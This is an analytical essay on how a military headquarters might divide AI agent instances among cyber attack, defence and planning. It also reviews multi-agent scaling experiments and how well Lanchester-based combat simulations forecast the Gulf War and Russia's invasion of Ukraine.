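Suppose a headquarters has 1,400 AI instances to divide among cyber attack, network defence and planning. Finding the split with the highest total value is an optimisation problem. Let *n* instances be worth 3√*n* on attack, 2√*n* on defence and √*n* on planning. The weights 3, 2 and 1 reflect how much the commander cares about each task. Because of the square root, each extra instance adds less value than the one before. The first 100 planning instances are worth 10, and it takes another 300 to add 10 more.

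The best split is 900 on attack, 400 on defence and 100 on planning, which is worth

(3 × 30) + (2 × 20) + (1 × 10) = 140.

At the best split, moving an instance from one task to another can't raise the total, so one more instance must add about the same amount on every task. On a task with weight *w* and *n* instances, one more adds about *w*/(2√*n*). These amounts are equal only if √*n* is proportional to *w*, so *n* must be proportional to *w*². The squares of the weights are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. Dividing the 1,400 instances by 14 gives 100 per unit, so attack gets 900, defence 400 and planning 100. One more instance would then add about 3/60 on attack, 2/40 on defence and 1/20 on planning, all equal to 0.05.

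Because each task's share is proportional to the square of its weight, small differences in priority move many agents. Attack has one and a half times the weight of defence but gets more than twice as many instances. The split also depends on how quickly the value of adding instances flattens. If value grew with the fourth root of *n*, which flattens faster than the square root, the same weights would put 772 instances on attack, 450 on defence and 178 on planning. If it grew with *n* to the power of three-quarters, which flattens more slowly, they would put 1,157 on attack and only 14 on planning. So a commander's priorities, even stated as exact numbers, don't determine the split on their own.

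An allocation layer could find the split by assigning instances one at a time, each to the task where it adds the most. This takes a fraction of a second, and the layer can repeat it whenever the weights change.

### When a wrong forecast matters

If the enemy's networks are harder to enter than the headquarters believed, and attack is really worth 2√*n*, the split of 900, 400 and 100 yields 110. The best split, about 622, 622 and 156, yields 112. The headquarters overestimated attack by 50 per cent but lost only 2 per cent of the value. The loss is small because, near the best split, an instance adds almost as much on one task as on another, so misplacing even a few hundred makes little difference.

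Larger errors in the estimate leave the split further from the best result. If attack is worth only √*n*, a third of the estimate, the same split yields 80, while the best possible split yields 92. If the enemy has closed every way in and attack is worth nothing, the same split yields 50 and the best yields 84.

A split that falls only slightly short of a threshold can be as damaging as that last case. Suppose attack is worth 2√*n* and defence is worth nothing below 450 instances. This could happen if the network had 450 entrances, each needing one agent to watch it, and a skilled intruder could find any unwatched one. The 400 defenders achieve nothing, and the split yields 70. Moving only 50 instances from attack to defence raises the total to about 111.

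| Attack, defence, planning | Attack worth 3√*n* | Attack worth 2√*n* | Attack worth 2√*n*, defence useless below 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 400, 100 | 140 | 110 | 70 |
| 850, 450, 100 | 140 | 111 | 111 |
| 700, 600, 100 | 138 | 112 | 112 |
| 622, 622, 156 | 137 | 112 | 112 |

Forecast errors therefore matter little where returns are smooth but a lot where there are thresholds. In the example, the error about attack loses 2 points and the missed threshold loses another 40.

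The table also shows that a split of 700, 600 and 100 gives up only about 1 per cent if the original estimates were right, and clears the threshold by 150 defenders. A headquarters that suspects a threshold but doesn't know where it lies can therefore leave a generous margin with little loss. A commander's floor could provide that margin if it were high enough, but the 30 per cent floor in the earlier sample order would come to 420 instances here, which is 30 below the threshold.

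Thresholds can also cause a layer that assigns instances one at a time to misallocate them. Each defender below the threshold adds nothing, so with the original weights the layer would put 1,260 instances on attack, 140 on planning and none on defence. Engineers can prevent this by making the layer also calculate the effect of moving many instances at once. But somebody has to discover the threshold first, or the layer will be set up as if defence improved smoothly with each added instance, and it will stop at 400 defenders.

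Smooth returns weaken the case for all three views about who should decide, because a commander's rough guess will then work nearly as well as a layer's exact calculation. Who decides matters more near a threshold, where the better decision-maker is the one more likely to know about the threshold. That could be an engineer who has tested the defences, or a captain who knows that one depot still runs on old equipment.

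### An opponent who can guess the split

So far the enemy has not responded. In a war it would divide its own agents too, and the value of 400 defenders would depend on how many attackers they faced. The standard model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game, which *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reviews for engineers. Two sides with limited forces divide them among several fronts at the same time, and whoever sends more to a front wins its full value. In one example, a defender divides computing power and security software among several websites while an attacker decides which to attack.

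The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921. Gross and Wagner named it Colonel Blotto and solved it for two fronts in a 1950 research memorandum to the US Air Force. Their solution remained the most advanced until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces on three or more fronts of equal value.

Suppose two sides with 900 agents each fight over three equally valuable networks. If one side always puts 300 on each, an enemy who knows this can send 450 to each of two networks and win both. Any other fixed split can also be beaten. The network with the most agents must have at least 300, so the enemy can ignore it and outnumber the other side on the remaining two, which have at most 600 between them.

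The solution is to choose the division at random. Each network gets between 0 and 600 agents, with every number equally likely, and the three numbers always add up to 900. If the enemy sends *y* agents to a network, up to 600, it wins there with probability *y*/600. Any agents beyond 600 are wasted, so its 900 agents win at most 900/600, or 1.5, networks on average, however it divides them. Even if the enemy knows the rule, it can't win more than half the networks on average unless it also knows the numbers chosen that night.

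Computers can solve much more complicated versions of the game. *From Duels to Battefields* (2016) gives a method whose running time stays manageable as the game grows, even with unequal forces and fronts of unequal value. According to *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024), there is still no general formula for games in which forces come in whole numbers. A headquarters could do without one, because it needs an answer only to its own game.

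This is a problem for the square-root calculation, because its results are predictable. An enemy with similar software who guessed the weights would also arrive at 900, 400 and 100, and would know how many defenders to expect. Secrecy helps, and so does a layer that can move agents once the attack begins. But a layer that always reacts the same way is predictable too, and an enemy could stage a noisy intrusion on one network to draw defenders away from another.

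A commander who lets software choose the split at random may have to defend the result. Under the rule above, a given network has fewer than 60 defenders about one night in ten. If intruders took it on such a night, an inquiry would ask why so few agents were guarding it, and "the software drew that number" would sound like negligence. She could reply that any predictable number would have been worse on average, and that guards vary their patrol times for the same reason, but this is a good answer only if she was prepared to order every split in the draw herself.

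She can make sure of this by excluding the results she couldn't justify, but she may then lose more networks on average. Suppose she guarantees each network 100 agents, so that none is ever nearly empty, and divides the other 600 at random in the same way. An enemy who knows this can ignore one network, send 450 agents to each of the others and win an average of 1.75 networks instead of 1.5. Some work, such as the legal checks on target lists, should stay out of the draw altogether.

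If the commander accepts a random order, software should probably make the draw, because people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns, such as avoiding repeats, that an opponent can learn. She would set the range and the layer would draw the number, which fits the middle view well.

Blotto gives each front to the side with more agents, but one agent that finds an unknown flaw may beat 500 that don't. It also treats one side's gain as the other's loss, so it can't represent an escalation that hurts both. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) makes the contests more realistic by having the two sides divide their soldiers and then play a separate game on each front. With these changes, the argument for unpredictability still holds in any contest where an enemy would benefit from knowing the split, but the exact odds no longer apply.

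### What experiments show about adding agents

The square-root curve was an assumption. The best-known attempt to measure what extra agents add comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent working alone with four kinds of group:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
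- Centralised agents get their tasks from a lead agent, which reviews their work.
- Decentralised agents debate with one another until they agree.
- Hybrid groups have a lead agent but also let the others exchange messages.

The original study tested nine models in these five arrangements on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. Each group had the same total computing budget as the single agent, much like a headquarters with a fixed pool of resources. A revised version added two sets of tasks and brought the total to 260. The table gives the best and worst group results relative to a single agent.

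| Task | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |
| Fixing software (added later) | −2% | −15% |
| Command-line work (added later) | +2% | −19% |

Across all six, the average effect of using a group was −0.3 per cent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) similarly reports that a team with two to three times the compute only tied with a single agent.

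Results differed greatly between tasks, which the average does not show. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the group used up its budget on messages.

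Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes the limit that such steps impose. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel, *n* workers speed it up by at most 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). With 100 agents, a job that is 90 per cent parallel runs at most about nine times faster, and one that is half parallel runs slightly less than twice as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that highly parallel coding jobs generally gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts, though the results varied by model.

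Kim and colleagues' most robust finding was that groups of agents helped less once a single agent could already do about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. They tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models will pass that mark on more sets of tasks. A value curve that a headquarters measured in spring could therefore be out of date after a model upgrade in autumn.

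They also built a formula to predict which arrangement would do best. In Google's own summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) say that it picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of "unseen tasks". But the revised paper limits the 87 per cent to new configurations within kinds of task that the formula had already covered, and reports that the formula had trouble predicting success rates on a kind it hadn't. An army's tasks are unlike any of the six, so the revised paper's narrower claim is the relevant one.

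Some of these results have already reached military readers in garbled form. *The Digital Battle Staff*, a paper self-published by a retired US Army officer (Marshall, 2026), uses the study to argue that armies' staff system solved the problem of coordinating agents long ago. Marshall writes that decentralised groups amplified errors 17.2 times, but in the study that figure is for independent agents, and the figure for decentralised groups is 7.8. Both numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, so they exaggerate the practical harm. Independent agents failed 63 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 53 per cent for an agent working alone.

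### From nine agents to a thousand

Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents, and the number of agents had no significant effect by itself in their formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 100 agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including developing an exploit for a web browser, and kept the best result.

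When the agents worked separately, the gains from adding more levelled off quickly. Twenty agents achieved between 60 and 94 per cent of the gain from 100, and 50 achieved between 81 and 100 per cent. A square-root curve would give roughly 40 and 70 per cent. If military tasks behave in the same way, the worked example assigns too many instances to the task that receives the most, and a headquarters should spread them more evenly.

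How the agents were organised mattered as much as how many there were. Ten teams of ten, with agents sharing notes inside each team, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27 per cent on average across all 12. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. The single team's score fell on all four as it grew from 64 agents to 100. Wang and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off in which teamwork raises the average result, but separate attempts give more chances of an unusually good one. They say several small teams get most of both benefits.

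The value of "100 agents on attack" depends on how the 100 are organised. Putting an agent in charge may not help, since teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager. This is a reason for an allocation layer to divide agents among different tasks without managing the work inside each one, but it doesn't discredit allocation layers themselves.

Even the amount of compute an agent uses changes with the size of its group. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications, and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. Groups of that size may not do the best work, but the finding means that 1,400 instances can use quite different amounts of compute depending on how a headquarters groups them.

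The experiments tested different kinds of planning, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In the Google and MIT study, where planning did worst of all, it meant getting steps in the right order in Minecraft. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that planning was the best use of extra agents. Their agents had to rebuild programs that they could run but not look inside, so planning meant exploring an unknown program, which many agents can do at once. A dollar spent on planning agents produced about 1.6 times as much improvement as a dollar spent on writing or checking code, and more planners kept helping after more writers and checkers had stopped. When the researchers used a different test that supplied the outline of the program, writing code became the best use of extra agents.

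Military planning includes both kinds of work. Agents can study a dozen possible river crossings in parallel, but the parts of the timetable for the crossing the commander chooses have to fit together. A headquarters that used either study's curve for "planning" could badly misjudge half of its planners.

A headquarters would have to measure its own curves, which also takes compute. Samway and colleagues treat the design of a team as an optimisation under a budget, much like the worked example, but say they can't solve it exactly because every configuration needs a full round of tests. Instead, they changed one choice at a time. A headquarters dividing 1,400 instances among three tasks has 982,101 possible splits, or 120 if it moves them in blocks of 100. If the tasks don't affect one another, it can measure each task's curve separately, in only 45 tests. But the tasks probably do affect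 one another, since attack agents achieve little without a plan.

A small trial may be enough for some tasks. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes using a pilot with two, three and five agents to predict how much independent work a group of 30 will contribute, with an average error of at most 12 per cent. An error of that size would hardly matter if the contribution changed smoothly with group size, but a pilot with five agents can't reveal a threshold at 450 agents.

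### Where the weights and curves come from

No test can supply the weights, so the commander has to. But she is unlikely to think of the supply network as worth two-thirds of the enemy's radar, and an order to "protect supply first" doesn't contain a number. Software could infer the weights from a choice she finds easier, such as how to divide the agents. If she prefers 700 on attack, 600 on defence and 100 on planning, the square-root curves imply weights of about 2.6, 2.4 and 1. The software could then show her that she is treating attack and defence as almost equal, and she could confirm or correct that. If the curves are wrong, though, the inferred weights will be too.

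An army can estimate the curves for attack and defence partly from tests. Wang and colleagues could keep the best of 100 attempts only because a program scored every one. An army can score an exploit by running it on a copy of the target, as long as the copy is accurate. It can test defenders by having its own hackers attack them, although this measures performance against those hackers and is a weaker guide to performance against an enemy with different methods.

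Planning is much harder to score, because nobody knows how good a plan was until a force has carried it out, and even then nobody sees how the rejected plans would have ended. A headquarters that wants a value curve for its planning agents must get it from simulated battles, whose combat equations may be wrong. If it runs many splits through the simulation and picks the one with the highest score, it will tend to pick one whose simulated score is too high.

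## How combat simulations produce forecasts, and how these have matched real wars

Armies have used computers to score battle plans for more than half a century, so there is a record of how accurate those scores were. The basic method has changed less than the computers have. Analysts turn a plan into a scenario, decide what each side does, calculate the losses, rerun the simulation with different inputs, and rank the plans by their results.

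### Building the scenario and choosing the moves

Suppose a brigade has to take a town from a smaller enemy force, and its staff want to use a simulation to compare attacking tonight with attacking tomorrow. They first enter the terrain, the weather, and both sides' units and weapons, relying on intelligence for the enemy's. Every entry is a simplification. For example, in the mid-1990s the RAND Corporation's campaign model, JICM, represented the world as nearly 1,000 places and 2,000 links between them, and forces could move only along the links, according to The Dupuy Institute, a research group that compares combat models with history and has its own model.

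In 2016, RAND's Shlapak and Johnson studied a possible Russian invasion of the Baltic states. They judged existing models ill-suited to scattered forces manoeuvring over open country, so they used a paper map with counters. They concluded that Russia could overrun Estonia and Latvia in as few as 60 hours. The Dupuy Institute suspects that the links along which JICM, one of those models, moves forces were part of the problem, since a simulation can't be used to recommend a flanking move that its map can't represent.

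Next, the simulation needs a way to make each side's decisions. In a closed simulation, fixed rules make them. For example, a battalion might withdraw after losing 30 per cent of its vehicles. In an interactive one, people pause the battle and give orders. AI could replace both the rules and the people. According to DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), a summary from the Pentagon's testing office, DARPA wanted AI to generate enemy brigades that adapt to what US forces do, because the people who play the enemy in Army war games rely on long-established tactics. Language models can also play the commanders, though they have decision-making tendencies of their own.

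### Calculating the losses

Many models calculate losses with equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units on each side, and let *a* and *b* be their effectiveness, meaning the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. If everyone can see and aim at a target, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

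d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

The quantity *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight because its rate of change is −2*abAB* + 2*abAB* = 0. If both sides fight to the last unit, the winner is therefore the side whose effectiveness times the square of its numbers is greater, a result known as Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

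Suppose side A has 1,000 units with an effectiveness of 1, which gives it a strength of 1,000² × 1, or 1,000,000. Side B has 800 units with an effectiveness of 1.5, which gives it a strength of 800² × 1.5, or 960,000. A wins and has √40,000, or 200, units left. If B's effectiveness is 1.6, its strength is 1,024,000, and B wins with about 122 units left. An increase of about 7 per cent in B's effectiveness changes the winner, and intelligence officers would find it hard to estimate a foreign army's effectiveness that closely.

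The choice of equation can also reverse the winner, even when the forces stay the same. If both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets, losses also depend on how many targets are there, and a force's strength is its effectiveness times its number of units, without squaring. Under this linear law, B's 800 units with an effectiveness of 1.5 have a strength of 1,200 against A's 1,000, so B wins with about 133 units left.

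### Repeating the battle and ranking the plans

Since nobody knows the enemy's exact effectiveness, analysts run the battle many times with different values. Under the square law, A wins whenever B's effectiveness is below 1.5625. A wins about 54 per cent of the runs if analysts treat every value from 1.4 to 1.7 as equally likely, and about 88 per cent if they use 1.3 to 1.6 instead. Ten thousand runs would estimate either figure to within about one percentage point, but analysts couldn't tell from them which range was right, and the choice of range changes the result by more than 30 points. The probability-weighted analysis that Tadross and Jonker promise commanders would depend on many such choices.

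The last step is to rank the plans. If the brigade waits until tomorrow, it will have 100 more units, but the enemy will have time to dig in, which the staff expect to raise the enemy's effectiveness from 1.5 to 1.7. The table gives the results under the square law, first with the staff's estimates and then with two kinds of error.

| Enemy's true effectiveness | Attack tonight with 1,000 | Attack tomorrow with 1,100 |
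|---|---|---|
| As estimated (1.5 tonight, 1.7 tomorrow) | A wins, 200 left | A wins, 349 left |
| 10 per cent higher throughout (1.65, 1.87) | B wins, 184 left | A wins, 115 left |
| Higher only tomorrow (1.5, 1.9) | A wins, 200 left | B wins, 56 left |

In the second row, the staff badly misjudge how each battle would go but still pick the better plan, because the error affects both plans and much of it cancels out in the comparison. In the third row, they misjudge only how well the enemy digs in overnight, and they pick the losing plan.

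Analysts often trust a simulation's ranking of options more than its forecast, because errors that affect all the options similarly tend to cancel out when they are compared. But errors are less likely to cancel out when a headquarters compares ways to divide AI agents among tasks, because exaggerating the effect of cyber attack makes only the splits with many attack agents look better.

### What AI changes

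The Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the Thunderforge project, expects it to help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). Here, resource allocation means dividing forces across a region, which is close to using a simulation layer to decide how to divide AI agents. Scale AI supplies Thunderforge's AI agents, Anduril supplies a platform called Lattice, and Microsoft supplies a language model (DefenseScoop, 2025).

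beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents that criticise a war plan from the viewpoint of different domains and point out weaknesses that human planners missed. The Indo-Pacific Command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was at an early stage. The developers intended to connect the agents to the Pentagon's own simulations, including a DARPA system called SAFE-SiM.

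Bob Stephenson, an official at the command, also described plans to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. Planners can use such exercises to judge whether the tool is useful, but not whether its forecasts are accurate, because the enemy and the losses are simulated too.

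The Air Force has gone further in public with WarMatrix, which it first used in a two-week war game that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part and played just over six moves, each covering 24 hours of fighting. The system records decisions and evidence, which should make it easier to find a bad assumption later, and people still play a central part in adjudication. This is much slower than running thousands of battles in a night. WarMatrix also "integrates existing models", so AI speeds up the work around the loss calculations but doesn't make the calculations more accurate.

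AI may help more with simulating decisions. In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for war games in which AI agents represent "every entity" and react to events on their own (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war, even on the American side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate." The fog of war is a commander's uncertainty about where forces are and what is happening to them, and a simulation that leaves it out will favour complicated plans that need everyone to know what everyone else is doing.

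Niewood thought that AI personas of commanders and operators might help, and he plans to use the same tools for the enemy side. He agreed that this could be especially useful for simulating China, which has not fought a major regional war recently. This lack of recent experience also makes it hard to tell whether an AI persona of a Chinese commander behaves like a real commander.

Other projects cover parts of the same process. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action and went to a large experiment at Fort Irwin in July 2026. Ender's Foundry, the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's simulation project, has the widest aim, which is to accelerate "AI-enabled simulation capabilities" and the "feedback loops" between simulation, development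 and operations. Those loops could supply the testing that older models lacked if they compared forecasts with what later happened, but the office doesn't promise this in its one-sentence description of the project.

DARPA tried something similar in 2008 with Deep Green. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, the agency wanted commanders to prepare options before they needed them, instead of repairing a plan after it failed. One part of the system, Commander's Associate, would generate courses of action, and another, Blitzkrieg, would simulate a brigade's battle and its possible outcomes. USC had a $5.9 million share of the work, and USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) adds that the system might find extra computing power on its own if the situation became dire enough. That would have been an early form of AI deciding how much compute simulation gets.

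Deep Green does not seem to have changed how US commands plan. In 2026 Tadross and Jonker still described plans that take two years to write, are often obsolete by the time they are printed, and sit in binders. They sell the replacement, so they have reason to criticize the old process, but the Pentagon wouldn't be paying for Thunderforge if Deep Green had already fixed these problems.

### Tests against Kursk and the Ardennes

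Researchers can test loss equations against the daily records of past battles. The Dupuy Institute compiled such records for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, and for the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) looked for the effectiveness values that best matched both sets of records. No law with constant effectiveness fitted particularly well, including the square, linear and logarithmic laws.

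Lucas and Turkes also found that the choice of law hardly mattered, since each gave about the same result with the right values. This does not help forecasters, because Lucas and Turkes could choose the values after seeing the losses, while a staff planning an attack has to take the values from another battle or guess. The square and linear laws can predict opposite winners from the same inputs, as in the example of sides A and B.

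How well the laws fit also depends on the choice of data. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, included the whole campaign and its air sorties and found, contrary to earlier work, that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Dinges later counted only the troops who were fighting at Kursk each day. The linear law then explained about 62 per cent of the variation, and the square law 29 per cent. This is a clear improvement, but nobody knows which troops will be fighting on each day of a future battle.

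The Dupuy Institute counts nine tests of Lanchester's equations against historical data, none of which established the square law for ground combat. The institute has a rival model, and its researchers compiled the data used in all nine tests, but it had no part in eight of the tests themselves. In the passage the institute quotes, Lanchester wrote that his law applied "broadly, if imperfectly" to military operations, and that special conditions on land could suspend or mask it. The institute therefore goes too far when it claims that he didn't think the law should apply on land.

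Tests of whole simulations are rarer. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) calls the testing of CEM, an Army campaign model, one of the few real validations by anyone outside the institute. The Army's analysts no longer use CEM. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* compared simulations with evidence of how casualty rates vary in real fighting and found that the simulations failed to reproduce significant patterns.

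Insiders have long complained about this. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) reports that in 1975 John Stockfisch, a RAND analyst, wanted many model builders to do empirical work instead. In 1980 GAO, Congress's auditor, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "relatively primitive".

The best-known critique is *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a RAND paper that grew out of a workshop of people who had built and used such models. Davis and Blumenthal called the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed". They argued that the department was spending heavily on connecting models to one another and taking far too little interest in whether the models were right. No office was responsible for the underlying science, so they asked for one that would support historical research and publish comparisons between models. They also wanted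 commanders to use models to explore what might happen, not as "answer machines".

Davis and Blumenthal criticized only models of fighting between forces of battalion size and above, not engineering or logistics models. Their paper is 35 years old, and The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that three modelers, Alt, Morey and Larimer, published a partial rebuttal of its version of the argument in 2018. But connecting AI agents to existing simulations is the kind of progress that worried Davis and Blumenthal, because it makes the models easier to use without making them more accurate.

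### The Gulf War of 1991

Before the US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, officials and scholars published or leaked unusually many forecasts of the war. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects them.

| Forecast | Method | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and National Security Council, as reported in September 1990 | Reportedly computer models | 20,000–30,000 | Not given |
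| US Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Not given | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | Computer model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Barry Posen, MIT | Casualty rates from earlier wars | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Judgment of the two armies' quality | Not given | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Actual US losses in action | | 615 | 148 |

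The medical staff's forecast of deaths was 47 times too high, and the low end of Epstein's range was seven times too high. Biddle (1996) finds in *Victory Misunderstood* that every published forecast overestimated the losses. The closest was three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. Forecasts of the war's length were no more accurate. The US Third Army expected the war to last six months, according to *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, but it lasted six weeks, with about four days of ground fighting.

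The earliest official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack on the Iraqi lines. The government chose a flanking attack through the desert instead, partly because of the expected casualties. Nobody can know how many soldiers a frontal attack would have killed, so those estimates may have been more accurate than they look, and they may have saved lives even if they were wrong. But the change of plan doesn't excuse estimates made long afterwards, such as the Army personnel command's forecast in mid-February 1991 of 20,000 casualties in the first five days of ground combat.

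Trevor Dupuy published a forecast of the 1990-91 Gulf War from his own model. The Dupuy Institute, which is named after him, acknowledges in *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) that actual casualties fell below even the lowest estimate in his range, which allowed for an error of 50 per cent. His estimate of the war's total length was close. Many of his inputs were wrong. He assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops and a coalition ground force of 435,000. The coalition actually had about 540,000 and, after bombing and desertions, faced only 200,000 to 220,000. Under Lanchester's square law, these errors in troop numbers alone would understate the coalition's relative strength about eightfold.

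After the war, Dupuy reran his model with better assumptions and got 70 Americans killed and 417 wounded in the ground fighting. He didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't check the calculation. A modeler who already knows the actual result can also adjust the assumptions, even without meaning to, until the model matches it.

Epstein blamed the Iraqis for his error. "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply," he told the Los Angeles Times (*Doomsday for War Forecasts*, 1991). Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* (1995) similarly describes an Iraqi army with little in the way of defences, tactics, morale or leadership. That description fits the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers, but Biddle shows that the elite Republican Guard fought back. In one action, at a map line called 73 Easting, a US troop of 21 armoured vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi ones in about 40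 minutes. Under the square law, each American vehicle would have to be about 11 times as effective as an Iraqi one just to fight to a draw.

Biddle attributes the result to a combination of new American technology and Iraqi mistakes. To test this, he replayed the battle in an Army simulation, changing some features and holding others fixed. He concluded that against a more skilled enemy, the coalition's losses would probably have matched or exceeded the pre-war forecasts. If he is right, the forecasters' biggest mistake was to count Iraq's weapons without considering how badly its soldiers would use them. His own study is a better use of simulation because it started from minute-by-minute records of a real battle.

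The false forecasts also led the coalition to overstock. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, had stocked supplies for 60 days and told reporters that he wouldn't have done so if he had expected such an easy fight. A cautious staff may deliberately estimate high, because underestimating an enemy can lose a battle, while overestimating one wastes supplies and shipping. A layer that treated such an estimate as a neutral forecast would send too many forces against the most feared threat.

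### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022, US intelligence agencies expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two at most, according to The Intercept (2022). The CIA was already planning support for an insurgency against a Russian occupation. Georgetown University (2024) gives a Western forecast of 48 to 72 hours. Ukraine kept Kyiv, and the war went on for years.

It is harder to tell how far computer models were responsible. In March 2022, according to The Hill, General David Berger, commandant of the US Marine Corps, said that such models "would have said Russia wins in 72 to 96 hours" and couldn't explain why Ukraine was still holding out. He named no particular run, and his wording suggests that he was describing what the models would have produced. His remark is therefore weak evidence of how the models performed, though it is good evidence of what a senior officer thought of them.

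Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, attribute the mistaken forecasts to shared assumptions. Western analysts believed that Russia had modernised its forces and would control the air, and that Ukraine would collapse quickly. Cohen and O'Brien examined 181 publications from 26 think tanks and found that most of the analysis came from ten to twenty experts in Washington, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?*. When so few people supply the assumptions, additional forecasts add little independent evidence, and a thousand AI agents running on the same model would have a similar problem.

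Cohen and O'Brien link the forecast to the West's early hesitation to send Ukraine critical supplies. A government that expects an ally to lose within days has little reason to send equipment that takes weeks to arrive. If Ukraine had then lost because it lacked weapons, the forecast would have looked correct.

Analysts overrated the defender, Iraq, in 1991 and the attacker, Russia, in 2022. Both armies had impressive equipment, and analysts misjudged how well people would fight. These failures are famous, so they don't show how often less prominent forecasts are right. The 2026 war with Iran could provide another test if the Pentagon released its prewar forecasts. Lacey's figure of 13,000 strikes measures how much force the US used, not whether anyone had predicted the effects.

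### What simulations do well and badly

Simulations are most reliable where engineers can measure the inputs and repeat the event. A test range can fire the same type of missile at the same type of armour many times to measure how often it penetrates. Logistics staff also know how much a truck carries. If 200 trucks each carry 10 tonnes twice a day, they deliver 4,000 tonnes. If the true load is 7 per cent smaller, they deliver 3,720 tonnes, whereas a 7 per cent difference reversed the winner in Lanchester's example. But a logistics model assumes that people maintain the trucks and drive them to the right place, and logistical failures helped to stall the Russian advance in 2022.

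Morale is much harder to measure. The square-law example assumed that both sides fight to the last unit, which almost never happens. Suppose instead that each side withdraws after losing 30 per cent. With B's effectiveness at 1.5, B reaches that point first, and A wins. But if B withdraws only after losing 32 per cent, A reaches its limit first and B wins. Nobody can measure an army's tolerance for losses to within two percentage points. According to The Dupuy Institute, why units stop attacking or defending is among the least studied questions about combat, with only two known studies since 1954, though most models contain some rule for it.

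Surprise is hard to model for a related reason. A modeler can include a surprise attack that someone has thought of, but the most damaging attacks are the ones nobody on the staff expected. Political will can matter even more. PBS's *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (2022) reports that before the invasion of Ukraine, someone in a private briefing asked US intelligence officials whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would lead a historic resistance like Churchill or flee as Afghanistan's president had. The answer depended largely on Zelenskyy's own decision, which simulated tank battles could not have predicted.

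A headquarters can still use a simulation to find out which unknowns matter. If one plan wins at every plausible level of enemy morale and another wins only when morale is low, the commander learns that the second plan depends on morale, even if she can't forecast it. She can also look for conditions that would make her preferred plan fail, and send scouts or analysts to check whether they hold.

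### Why cyber operations are harder still

Cyber operations have few of the regularities that make even rough loss equations possible. In a large ground battle, thousands of shots hit or miss mostly independently, so their results average out. A cyber attack may depend on a single flaw shared by every machine running the same software.

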